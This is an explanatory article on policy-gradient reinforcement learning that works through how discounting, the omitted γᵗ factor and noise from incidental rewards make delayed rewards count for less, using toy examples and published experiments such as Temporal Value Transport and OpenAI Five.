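# Immediate and delayed rewards in policy-gradient training: whether unequal gradient signals favour short-term behaviour

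## What is the claim, and how does a reward become a change in the weights?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning methods, adjust the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine what it does) in the direction that raises expected reward. They estimate that direction from samples of the network's own behaviour. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and now use it for language models too.

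Policy-gradient training has to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, observe that existing algorithms struggle when a delay separates an action from its reward. A further argument is that if a reward soon after an action gives a stronger or less noisy training signal than a late one, training should favour quick rewards, even where waiting would earn more. A system could then become short-sighted although nobody designed it to be. Whether this argument holds depends a good deal on what "signal" means, and defining it requires tracing how a reward changes the weights.

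### Policies, episodes, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the rule is a probability distribution, where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s (the current situation). The weights, θ, determine these probabilities. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next word or word-piece.

An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a game or a conversation. Episodes need not have a fixed length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot, where the length depends both on the program's decisions and on the user's replies. At each step t the policy draws an action aₜ, and the environment supplies a reward rₜ, a single number that is often zero. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action:

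Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + … up to the end of the episode.

The reward rₜ counts as following aₜ immediately. Training aims for a policy with a high expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy might produce.

Many algorithms use a weighted sum instead. They multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step of delay, so the return is rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, gives an intuitive reason, that cash now is better than cash later, and a mathematical one, that the sum of rewards over an endless episode may not converge without discounting. Because discounting favours early rewards by design, the derivation below sets γ to 1.

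### From the return to the gradient

The expected return J is the sum, over every possible episode τ, of the episode's probability P(τ) times its total reward R(τ). Changing the weights changes how probable each episode is, but not how much reward a given episode contains. The gradient of J, ∇J, is therefore the sum of ∇P(τ) × R(τ) over all episodes.

Nobody can compute that sum for a realistic task, because the list is far too long. What one can do is run the policy and average over the episodes that come out. To turn the sum into an average, multiply and divide each entry by P(τ). By a rule of calculus, ∇P(τ) / P(τ) equals ∇ log P(τ), which gives

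∇J = E( ∇ log P(τ) × R(τ) ),

where E stands for the average over episodes drawn from the policy. The probability of an episode is a product of many factors: the probability of the starting state, of each action, and of each move from one state to the next. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action probabilities depend on the weights. The rest vanishes from the gradient:

∇J = E( Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × R(τ) ).

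The score of an action, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable in that state. The update multiplies the score by the reward, so a larger positive reward moves the weights further in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. The calculation needs only a record of what the policy did and what rewards it received, not a model of the environment.

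In this first version, each action's score multiplies the total reward of the episode, including reward that arrived before the action. Those earlier rewards contribute nothing to the gradient on average. In any given state, the action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights, so their gradients sum to 0, which means the score averages to zero over the policy's choices. An earlier reward is already fixed when the policy samples the action, so its product with the score also averages to zero.

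The same reasoning does not remove the later rewards, because later events carry information about the action. OpenAI's *Proof for Don't Let the Past Distract You* gives the example of a person who decides each morning, at even odds, whether to go for a jog or go to work early. Events before the decision leave the odds at 50-50, but if we already know that the person went to work early, the chance of a jog that morning is zero. Similarly, the score no longer averages to zero once we condition on events that follow the action.

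There is a practical gain in removing the earlier rewards. As OpenAI's *Part 3* explains, their terms have zero mean but non-zero variance, so they add noise to the estimate and contribute nothing else. What remains is

∇J = E( Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Gₜ ),

the score of each action times the return that follows it. This is the basic policy-gradient estimator, and the algorithm that applies it episode by episode is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

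### One term for each later reward

The return is a sum of rewards, so the update for a single action has one term for each reward that comes after it. The terms for a three-step episode are as follows, where k is the delay between action and reward.

| | Reward r₀ | Reward r₁ | Reward r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a₀ | score₀ × r₀ (k = 0) | score₀ × r₁ (k = 1) | score₀ × r₂ (k = 2) |
| Action a₁ | drops out | score₁ × r₁ (k = 0) | score₁ × r₂ (k = 1) |
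| Action a₂ | drops out | drops out | score₂ × r₂ (k = 0) |

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) gives the update in the same triangular pattern, with each term multiplied by γ to the power of its delay.

"The gradient signal of a delayed reward" now has an exact meaning: it is the expected value of the score of aₜ times rₜ₊ₖ. For a given state s it works out as

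Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × E( rₜ₊ₖ | s, a ),

where the sum runs over the available actions and the last factor is the average reward k steps later, given that the policy took action a. If that average is the same for every action, the gradients sum to zero again and the signal is nil. A reward that the action cannot influence therefore behaves like a reward from before the action, in that it averages out and leaves only noise. But a later reward has nothing in its timing to mark it as irrelevant, so the algorithm cannot simply delete it.

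The delay k is easy to confuse with the time step t. In the table, t is the row and k is the distance from the diagonal. Action a₂ comes last in the episode, but its reward is still immediate. One source of the confusion is that γ can appear in two places in the formulas. When the objective is the discounted return from the start of the episode, the update in *Reinforcement Learning* has a factor γᵗ in front of the score, as well as powers of γ inside the return. The factor γᵗ shrinks the whole update for a late action, however soon its rewards arrive. Only the powers inside the return treat immediate and delayed rewards differently, which is the difference that matters for the argument about short-term behaviour.

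Part of the literature uses "delay" to mean something other than k. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, studies systems that observe the state late or whose actions take effect late, such as a robot whose sensors need time to respond.

### Baselines, critics and noise

Practical algorithms almost always subtract a baseline from the return. The baseline is a reference value that may depend on the state but not on the action. Because the score averages to zero, subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected update, but a well-chosen baseline makes individual updates much less noisy. Weaver and Tao report a 1990 result by Peter Dayan that, for a choice between two actions with immediate rewards, the baseline that gives the least noisy updates weights each action's average reward by the probability of the *other* action. When the two actions are equally likely, this baseline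 equals the overall average reward.

The commonest baseline is the value of the state, V(s), which is the expected return from s under the current policy. With this choice, the factor that multiplies the score becomes an estimate of the advantage: how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. One step of training then reads

new θ = old θ + α × (Gₜ − V(sₜ)) × score,

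where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) matches these pieces to the name REINFORCE, which is an acronym of sorts. The "nonnegative factor" in it is α, the "offset reinforcement" is the return minus the baseline, and the "characteristic eligibility" is the score.

In practice nobody knows V(s) exactly, so a second learned function, the critic, estimates it. Besides supplying the baseline, the critic can predict later rewards. The algorithm then adds the next one or two observed rewards to the critic's prediction for everything afterwards. Generalized advantage estimation, a widely used method of this kind, has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The higher λ is, the more the estimate relies on observed later rewards and the less on the critic.

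An estimated update can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the expected update and the true gradient of the stated objective, and variance is the spread of the estimate around its own average. Averaging over more episodes reduces variance but not bias. Whether an update is biased depends on the objective. An update that discounts later rewards can be unbiased for the discounted return but biased for the plain sum of rewards. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) take the plain sum as the objective, so they describe discounting as bias that practitioners accept to reduce variance.

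The same paper combines the expected update and its variance in the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the expected update divided by the estimate's total variance across all the weights. At a ratio of 1, the typical error in an update is as large as the expected update. *h1* (2025) applies this ratio to language models that learn to reason over longer horizons.

### The claim in three parts

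With these terms in place, the argument separates into three statements:

1. The term for a delayed reward has a smaller expected value than the term for an equally large reward that the same action brings at once.
2. The term for a delayed reward comes with more noise.
3. Either of these makes the learned behaviour more short-term than the rewards themselves call for.

The words "equally large" in the first statement keep the comparison fair. A late reward that is small, or that hardly depends on the action, will give a weak signal for reasons unrelated to its delay.

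People often treat the first two statements as one. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), for instance, describes the signal that a late reward gives for early decisions as "weak, high-variance" and calls it a long-standing obstacle for trial-and-error learning. "Weak" belongs to the first statement and "high-variance" to the second, and either can be true without the other. A signal may be small but very consistent from one episode to the next, or it may have its full expected size and still be hard to detect in any single batch of episodes.

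The third statement differs from the first two because it concerns where training ends up. A policy can improve slowly or unsteadily and still arrive at the better action, so evidence that algorithms have trouble with delayed rewards does not by itself establish the third statement. The likely causes also support different statements. Discounting affects the expected signal, and unrelated rewards during the delay affect the noise. Other possible causes are late rewards that the policy almost never reaches and errors in the critic's predictions.

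### A choice between 1 now and 2 later

A small example lets us check each statement separately. The policy makes a single choice between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately, and action B gives a reward of 2 after k steps. During those k steps, the policy also receives incidental rewards, which have the same distribution whichever action it chose. The episode then ends. Let X be the sum of the incidental rewards and σ² the variance of X.

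Without discounting, A returns 1 + X and B returns 2 + X, so B is better by 1 on average. At the start, the policy chooses each action with equal probability, so the average return is 1.5 plus the mean of X. Using this average as the baseline also gives the least noisy gradient estimate at that point, because the two actions have scores of the same size.

The policy has a single parameter, θ, and chooses B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Training starts at θ = 0, where the odds are even. The score at that point is +½ if the policy draws B and −½ if it draws A, so a positive update makes B more likely. Before any baseline, one episode contributes these terms:

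| Action drawn | From the reward at delay 0 | From the incidental rewards | From the reward at delay k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −½ × 1 | −½ × X | −½ × 0 |
| B | +½ × 0 | +½ × X | +½ × 2 |

The set-up is artificial, but it resembles tasks that researchers have built to study delayed rewards. Hung and colleagues used episodes with three phases. In one of their tasks, the agent must first find a coloured square in a two-room maze, which earns nothing. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples for points, and finally has to pick the matching square from a set of four. In the main version, each apple is worth five points and the apple rewards have a variance of 630. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) uses a similar task called Key-to-Door, with a key in the first phase, apples in the second and a door that gives a reward in the third. It attributes the difficulty more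 to unrelated rewards during the delay than to the delay's length. The Delayed Effect task in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) is abstract, and its return is the sum of independent random rewards and a reward for the final state.

In the A/B example, the rewards conflict because the policy can get a reward of 1 or a reward of 2, but not both. In Key-to-Door, an agent can pick up the key and still collect every apple, so an agent that ignores the key misses a reward but has not chosen a quick reward over a slow one.

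The first statement is true if a delayed reward of 2 pushes θ upwards less, on average, than an immediate reward of 2. The second concerns how much the delay increases the spread of the updates. The third is true if θ settles below zero after long training, so that A is the more likely choice even though B gives the larger reward.

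## Does discounting make delayed rewards count for less?

Yes, whenever the discount factor γ is below 1, a delayed reward gives a smaller expected signal than an equally large immediate one. The term for a reward k steps after an action becomes score × γᵏ × reward, so its expected value shrinks by the factor γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, a reward 10 steps away keeps 90% of its weight, one 100 steps away keeps 37%, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%.

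Engineers often describe γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. The effective horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. It is only a rough scale, because rewards beyond it still count. If the same reward arrives at every step forever, those later rewards make up about 37% of the discounted total.

### The A/B choice with discounting

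In the example from the previous section, action A gives 1 immediately and action B gives 2 after k steps. Let p be the current probability of choosing B. The score is 1 − p when the policy draws B and −p when it draws A. The incidental rewards drop out on average, and the expected update to θ (before the learning rate) is

p(1 − p) × (2γᵏ − 1).

Without discounting, the bracket equals 1 at every delay, so the update always favours B. With discounting, the bracket falls as k grows. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 68 steps, B's reward has a discounted value of 1.01, slightly more than A's. At 69 steps, the value is 0.9997, so the expected update favours A even though B's undiscounted reward is twice as large.

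| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Shortest delay at which the update favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |

These figures assume that B's reward is twice A's. If it were only 10% larger, the update at γ = 0.99 would favour A at delays of 10 steps or more.

Delays below the threshold only slow learning. At 60 steps, the push towards B is about a tenth of its undiscounted size, but the policy still learns to choose B. From 69 steps on, the expected update points away from B at every value of θ, because p(1 − p) is always positive, so the probability of B falls towards zero. Larger batches and longer training don't help, because the error is in the expected update and not in the noise around it. At these delays, discounting makes the learned behaviour more short-term than the behaviour that would maximise undiscounted reward.

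### An objective or a device

Whether choosing A is a mistake depends on what the designers want. If they value a reward less for each step they have to wait, the discounted return is their objective, so A is the correct choice and the short-sightedness is part of the goal they set. Someone who could take the 1 and invest it at slightly over 1% per step would also choose A at a delay of 69 steps.

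More often, designers want the total reward and use γ to make training easier. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) observes that practitioners usually measure performance by the undiscounted return, even when they train with γ below 1. They accept the bias from discounting because it lowers variance by shrinking the contribution of distant and often noisy rewards.

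Discounting can improve performance even when the goal is the undiscounted return. Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They tried five values of γ from 0.95 to 1, ran each setting 30 times and compared the undiscounted returns. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually did worse. Lower variance explains part of the gain. They concluded from further experiments that predicting rewards over a longer horizon also makes it harder for a critic to learn useful internal features.

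That result does not hold for every task. Most of these robots receive reward for moving forward at every step, so behaviour that earns high reward over the next hundred steps tends to earn high reward over a thousand. In the A/B example, taking the quick reward rules out the larger one, so an agent biased towards quick rewards gets only half the available return.

### The critical discount factor

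In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy that maximizes the discounted return also maximizes the total reward if the discount factor γ is at or above a certain threshold. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, call this threshold the critical discount factor and trace it to a 1962 result by David Blackwell.

Their smallest example has two steps. Going left gives 0.5 and then 0.5 again, while going right gives 0 and then 2. Right has the larger total, but its discounted return, 2γ, exceeds left's 0.5 + 0.5γ only when γ is above 1/3. In the A/B example, the threshold is the value at which 2γᵏ = 1, which is about 0.933 for a delay of 10 steps, 0.9931 for 100 steps and 0.9993 for 1,000 steps. Because the threshold approaches 1 as the delay grows, no fixed γ below 1 favours the larger total reward in every task.

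A γ that is too low can also keep an agent from finishing a task. Tessler and Mannor also describe a grid in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, except in a puddle in the middle, where it loses only half a point per step. The best route to the goal has a total of −6.5. With γ below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends with −11, because the smaller loss at each step outweighs the heavily discounted benefit of finishing.

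Training may break down if γ is set very close to 1. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Tessler and Mannor varied γ between 0.9 and 1 and measured the undiscounted return. Performance was best at around 0.99. They attribute the worse results at lower values to short planning horizons and those at higher values to unstable learning. If a task's critical discount factor lies in the unstable range, the engineer has to choose between a biased objective and unreliable learning. Tessler and Mannor propose keeping γ low and learning a substitute reward that leads the short-horizon agent to behaviour with a high total reward.

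### The missing outer factor

Recall that the true gradient of the discounted objective also has a factor γᵗ in front of the score, the outer factor. It is there because the objective counts time from the start of the episode, so a reward at step t + k has the weight γᵗ⁺ᵏ, which is γᵗ × γᵏ. The gradient is

∇J = E( Σₜ γᵗ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Gₜ ),

where Gₜ is now the discounted return from step t.

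Most implementations leave out the outer factor. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library omit it, and that only one of the eight accompanying papers points this out.

The outer factor is left out for a practical reason. With γ = 0.99, it would give an action at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of an action at step 0, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. Zhang and colleagues restored the factor in PPO and compared the two versions on two simulated robots with six discount factors each, for 12 combinations. PPO without the factor did better in 8 of the 12, even though they scored both versions by the discounted return. They attribute this to the later steps improving the network's internal features.

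To test that explanation, they reversed the sign of the reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05 (about step 300 for γ = 0.99). Training on the later steps then pushed the policy towards the opposite of what it needed early on, and the version with the outer factor performed much better than the one without it in 10 of the 12 combinations. Omitting the factor therefore amounts to assuming that late steps are as useful for learning as early ones.

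The omission changes how much each decision counts relative to the others, which matters when the same weights govern several decisions, as they do in any neural network. It doesn't affect the balance between immediate and delayed rewards for any one action.

### An update that need not be a gradient

Without the outer factor, the update is no longer the gradient of the discounted objective. It is also not the gradient of the total reward, because the return inside it still contains γ. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas prove that for every γ below 1 there are tasks where the update is not the gradient of any function.

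The proof relies on a symmetry that every smooth gradient has. Suppose the weights are θ₁ and θ₂. The rate at which the slope along θ₁ changes as θ₂ moves must equal the rate at which the slope along θ₂ changes as θ₁ moves. Nota and Thomas construct a task with two decisions in which the usual update breaks this rule. The policy continues past the first decision with probability p₁, which depends on θ₁. It then chooses correctly at the second decision with probability p₂, which depends on θ₂, and earns a reward of 1 only if it does both. The expected update is

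- for θ₁: γ × p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂
- for θ₂: p₁ × p₂(1 − p₂).

The first line contains γ because the reward is one step away from the first decision, while the second line has no γ because the reward immediately follows the second decision. The two rates of change therefore differ by a factor of γ and can agree only when γ = 1. Including the outer factor would remove the mismatch by putting a γ in the second line too.

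The revised version states the result's limits. The result concerns the average update over whole episodes under the current policy, with exact values instead of a critic's estimates. In some tasks, such as those with one-step episodes, the usual update is still a gradient. PPO also builds a temporary objective from each batch of data, and that objective has a gradient. An update can improve an objective without being its gradient, so we cannot conclude from the theorem alone whether training ends in a good or bad policy.

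### Where the update can lead

Nota and Thomas answer that question with two examples, both using exact expected updates so that noise plays no part.

Their first example is, in effect, the A/B choice with γ = ½ and k = 2. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other gives a reward of 2 two steps later, discounted to ½. If q is the probability of the quick action, the discounted objective is ½ + ½q and the total reward is 2 − q. The expected update is ½q(1 − q), which is positive whenever 0 < q < 1, so q approaches 1. The limiting policy maximises the discounted objective but minimises the total reward.

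Restoring the outer factor γᵗ would change nothing here, because the only decision that matters comes at step 0, where γᵗ equals 1. The problem is the usual effect of setting γ below the critical value, which is about 0.71 in this task. A higher γ solves this task, but for any γ below 1, a long enough delay recreates the problem.

In the paper's second example, the outer factor does make the difference. The policy has a single parameter shared by all states, so it chooses action a₁ with the same probability q in each. The discount factor is 0, and the rewards are as follows.

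| | Reward at the first decision | Reward at the second decision | Final reward, fixed by the second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | +1 | −2 | +100 |
| a₂ | −1 | +2 | −100 |

Always choosing a₁ earns 99 in total, and always choosing a₂ earns −99. An agent that cares only about the reward at the first decision should also choose a₁. But with γ = 0, the usual update considers only the immediate reward at each decision. The first decision pushes the parameter towards a₁ with strength 2q(1 − q). The second pushes it towards a₂ with strength 4q(1 − q), because a₂'s immediate reward there is 4 points higher. The second push is always stronger, so q goes to zero. Training ends at the worst value for both objectives, −1 for the discounted return and −99 for the total.

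The failure comes from discounting the return at each decision while weighting all decisions equally. Either consistent choice would have avoided it. Keeping the outer factor γᵗ would give the second decision a weight of 0, leaving only the push towards a₁. With γ = 1, the update would count the difference of 200 in the final reward and again favour a₁.

Nobody trains a serious system with a discount factor of 0, but Nota and Thomas reply that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher if the episodes are long enough. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives a milder example. The policy must take one action in the first state and the opposite action in the second, but it can barely tell the two states apart. The usual update settles on a policy that earns 4γ/(1 + γ)² of the best achievable return, which is 89%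 for γ = 0.5 and 99.997% for γ = 0.99. In this task, at least, the missing factor reduces the return very little at ordinary values of γ.

Experimental results are also mixed. Pan and colleagues found that omitting the factor clearly hurt a basic policy-gradient method on some simulated control tasks, including balancing a pendulum. The harm shrank when they used a smaller learning rate, an optimizer such as Adam that adapts the step size for each weight, or a penalty on large changes to the policy. Many practical systems already use at least one of these, which may help explain why the omission so rarely causes visible problems. These remedies apply only to the outer factor and do not restore the weight that a delayed reward loses through γᵏ.

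### A biased approximation to the total reward

In *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, Nota (2022) views the usual update more favourably, as an approximation to the gradient of the total undiscounted reward. On this view, practitioners never wanted to optimize the discounted objective, so there is little point in criticizing the update for failing to follow it. He shows that the update equals this undiscounted gradient plus an error of at most a constant times (1 − γ).

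The error therefore disappears as γ approaches 1. Nota proves that if γ rises to 1 during training while the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, the method regains the standard guarantee of gradient ascent on the total reward, namely that the gradient tends to zero, as it would at a local optimum. The proof assumes a smoothness condition that, as he acknowledges, standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

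The constant in the bound can be large. In the A/B example, the error is 2(1 − γᵏ) times the size of the correct update. For small 1 − γ this is roughly 2k(1 − γ), so it grows with the delay. At γ = 0.99, the error is 19% of the correct update when the delay is 10 steps and 127% when it is 100 steps, which is enough to reverse the update's direction. The approximation is good when the delays that matter are short compared with the effective horizon. With longer delays, even a γ close to 1 can produce the wrong policy, and the error remains if γ is held fixed throughout training.

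### How the choice of γ changes behaviour

In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) introduced a set of diagnostic tasks that each test a particular ability. One of them, the "discounting chain", tests the effects of discounting. An agent gets 1,000 episodes, and its score depends on regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. The tasks are simple so that a failure is easier to trace to a cause. If a large system plays badly, an engineer can use a small task to check whether the horizon is too short before investigating other explanations.

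The best-known evidence from a large system comes from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents, OpenAI Five, to play Dota 2, a competitive video game whose matches last tens of thousands of time steps. Each step lasts 0.133 seconds of game time, so the effective horizon is 0.133/(1 − γ) seconds. OpenAI took an agent already trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993) and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished.

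The choice of γ affected how well the agents played, as one would expect if a short horizon had been undervaluing late rewards. The experiment also shows that policy-gradient training could make use of rewards thousands of steps away, given enough data. But the researchers changed the horizon when the agent was already highly skilled, because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a long horizon would also have been best from the start.

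A companion paper, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), gives the discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. This corresponds to an effective horizon of 6,300 steps, roughly 14 minutes of play. According to the paper, the designers chose this high value to favour late rewards, such as destroying towers and winning the game, over quick gains such as kills.

More recent work on language models has used several discount factors at once. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason at length, rewarding correct answers and penalising repetition. The penalty worked best with a low γ, which concentrates it on the words that repeat. The reward for correctness worked better with a high γ, and performance fell when they set it too low. They call this result "short-term thinking"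 and suggest that the model received too little credit for the intermediate steps that lead to a right answer. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic, because at γ = 0.99 a word 1,000 steps before the end receives about one 23,000th of the final reward.

In robotics and games, engineers still commonly set γ slightly below 1 inside the return and leave out the outer factor. In language-model training, they often set γ to 1, which removes this particular bias. With γ = 1, the expected update in the A/B example favours B by the same amount at every delay.

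## Are delayed rewards noisier even when nothing is discounted?

With γ = 1, delay no longer shrinks the expected update, but a late reward can still be hard to learn from. An action's score multiplies the whole return, which also reflects chance events in the environment, the policy's random choices at later steps, and rewards that have nothing to do with the action. The unrelated part of the return averages out over many episodes but adds noise to the update from any single episode, and a longer delay usually allows more of this noise.

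### The A/B choice with incidental rewards

In the A/B example at even odds, incidental rewards with a mean of 0 and a total variance of 100 would typically shift the return by about 10 points, while the two actions differ by only 1. The table splits one such episode's contribution to θ into its parts. Positive values make B more likely.

| Part of the update | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward (1 after A) | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
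| Delayed reward (2 after B) | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Incidental rewards | 0 | 25 |
| Delayed and incidental rewards together | +0.5 | 25.25 |
| Full update, no baseline | +0.25 | 25.56 |
| Full update, baseline of 1.5 | +0.25 | 25 |

The term for B's reward has a variance of 0.25, the same as if the 2 points arrived immediately. Nearly all the noise comes from the incidental rewards. The estimator cannot include the reward at step k without also including any rewards that arrive between the action and that step.

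The full update points towards B on average, but its standard deviation is about 5, twenty times its mean. Averaging over a batch of 100 episodes cuts the standard deviation to about 0.5, still twice the mean. If the incidental rewards follow a bell curve, only about 69% of such batches push the policy towards B, and the rest push it towards the worse action.

Subtracting a constant baseline of 1.5, the average return, reduces the variance only from 25.6 to 25.0, because a baseline can remove only what is predictable before the action. If the incidental rewards averaged 50 instead of 0, the variance without a baseline would be about 688, and a baseline of 51.5 would reduce it to 25. The remaining 25 comes from the incidental rewards' variation around their average, which is unpredictable when the action is chosen.

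Suppose the incidental rewards are removed and the baseline is kept. If the policy draws A, the return of 1 is half a point below the baseline, so the update makes A less likely. If it draws B, the return of 2 is half a point above, so the update makes B more likely. Both contributions to the gradient are exactly +0.25, so the variance is zero and one episode is enough to find the right direction, whether B's reward arrives after one step or a thousand.

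Delay makes the signal noisier through the random rewards that arrive between an action and the action's own reward. If each step of waiting adds an independent incidental reward with a variance of 1, the total variance equals the number of steps of delay, and the signal-to-noise ratio of a single episode is 1 divided by four times the delay.

| Delay (steps) | Total incidental variance | Batches of 100 episodes that point towards B | Batch size needed for 95% |
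|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | over 99.9% | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 94% | about 110 |
| 100 | 100 | 69% | about 1,080 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 56% | about 10,800 |

A longer delay does not always mean more noise, though. A single incidental reward with a variance of 100 adds as much noise as a hundred independent ones with a variance of 1 each. Incidental rewards that rise and fall together add more noise than independent ones, because their total variance can grow with the square of the delay.

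Without discounting, the noise in the update depends on how much randomness follows the action, not on when the relevant reward arrives, because the estimator adds up all later rewards before multiplying by the score. If A's reward of 1 and B's reward of 2 both came immediately, and the same incidental rewards followed, the full update would be exactly as noisy as before. Immediate rewards make the update less noisy only if the episode ends soon afterwards or the estimator ignores or shrinks later rewards. In the A/B example, an estimator that stopped at delay 0 would have an average of −0.25 and a variance of 0.0625, so nearly every batch of 100 episodes would give an update in the same wrong direction.

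With the full return, the expected update still favours B. A later section discusses whether noise alone can change the final policy.

### Apples between an action and its reward

Hung and colleagues worked out the same relationship for their three-phase tasks, in which the apples of phase 2 (the distractor phase) separate the agent's unrewarded actions in phase 1 from the final reward in phase 3. For the phase-1 actions, without discounting, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is approximately

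SNR ≈ ‖E(Δθ)‖² / ( Var(apple rewards) × C + Var(Δθ without phase 2) ).

Here Δθ is the estimated update and C is the variance of the summed scores of the phase-1 actions, which does not depend on any reward. The apples average out of the numerator because phase-1 behaviour does not affect them. They appear in the denominator because their variance multiplies the variance of the scores. When the apple variance is large, the ratio is inversely proportional to it.

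In the A/B example, the squared expected update is 0.0625, C is ¼, the incidental variance is 100, and the baseline makes the last term zero. The ratio is 0.0625/25, or 1/400. The formula includes the variance of the distractor phase's rewards but not the length of the phase.

Averaging over S independent episodes multiplies the ratio by S, which is why larger batches are the standard remedy. But they require more data, and as Hung and colleagues point out, high enough distractor variance will cancel out the gain from any batch size.

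#### Separating memory from credit assignment

An agent could fail a three-phase task because it forgets phase 1. To test for this, the researchers built a passive version of the coloured-square task. The agent starts in a corridor facing the square, so it sees the colour without having to act. After 30 seconds of collecting apples, it must walk to whichever of four squares matches. The only decision that matters comes shortly before the reward, so the task requires memory over a long delay but no long-term credit assignment.

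One agent with an external memory solved the passive task even with γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of 25 steps, or less than two seconds. The agent was also trained to reconstruct each observation from the compressed summary it then stored. When the researchers varied the apple phase from 0 to 60 seconds, the number of episodes the agent needed stayed roughly the same. An agent with an LSTM (a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the past) and no external memory did only slightly better than chance.

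In the maze version, Active Visual Match, the behaviour to be learned (finding the square) comes more than 30 seconds before its reward, and the results depended on the apples:

- When apples were worth nothing, memory agents with γ close to 1 solved the task.
- When each apple was worth one point, a memory agent with γ = 0.998 still learned, but more slowly.
- When the researchers held the average apple reward fixed and raised its variance, performance broke down entirely.
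- In the main version, with a variance of 630, every comparison agent failed to learn to look for the square.

The figure of 630 follows from the task's design. Each of 120 places has an apple with probability 0.3, and each apple is worth five points. An agent that collects them all therefore earns 180 points on average, with a variance of 120 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 25 = 630 and a standard deviation of about 25 points. In phase 3, the right square is worth 10 points and a wrong one is worth 1, so searching the maze adds at most 9 points.

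Memory agents with γ = 0.96 scored about 4.5 in phase 3, compared with 3.25 for picking squares at random. They had learned to use the colour when they happened to see it, but not to look for it.

#### The same delay with less variance

Key-to-Door gives more direct evidence about noise because its final phase needs no memory, since the agent should walk to the door whether or not it has the key. The researchers kept the total value of the apples at about 36 points on average but concentrated it in fewer, more valuable apples. This raised the variance of the total in stages from about 25 to 361. Even undiscounted LSTM agents learned to pick up the key when the variance was low, and their performance fell steadily as it rose. The delay was the same throughout, so neither delay alone nor the lack of a large memory prevented the plain policy gradient from learning the task.

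Another comparison used a version of the task that always had 36 apples worth five points each, while the standard version had a random number with the same average. The fixed number also slowed learning at first. While an agent is still learning to collect apples, it collects a different number each episode, so its total reward varies. Once it collected them all reliably, this noise disappeared, and the disruption was much smaller than with a random number of apples, where the noise remained. The researchers also tried five learning rates on the noisy tasks, and their default worked best, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

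#### Carrying value back through memory

Their remedy, Temporal Value Transport (TVT), uses the agent's memory to carry credit back past the apple phase. At the door in phase 3, the agent can predict its reward only if it recalls whether it picked up the key, so training the prediction also trains it to retrieve that memory. TVT treats a strong retrieval as evidence that the two moments are linked. For each old memory, it multiplies the reward the critic predicts just after the retrieval by 0.9 and by the weight the retrieval gave that memory, then adds the result to the reward at the step when the agent stored it. A step in phase 1 thus receives an artificial immediate reward for its distant consequence.

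The rest of the algorithm uses γ = 0.96, so almost none of the apple reward counts towards the phase-1 actions. In Key-to-Door, the variance of the return during phase 1 was nearly two orders of magnitude lower than that of the undiscounted return. Early in training, the agent picks up the key by accident in a small fraction of episodes, which is enough for it to learn what to recall at the door.

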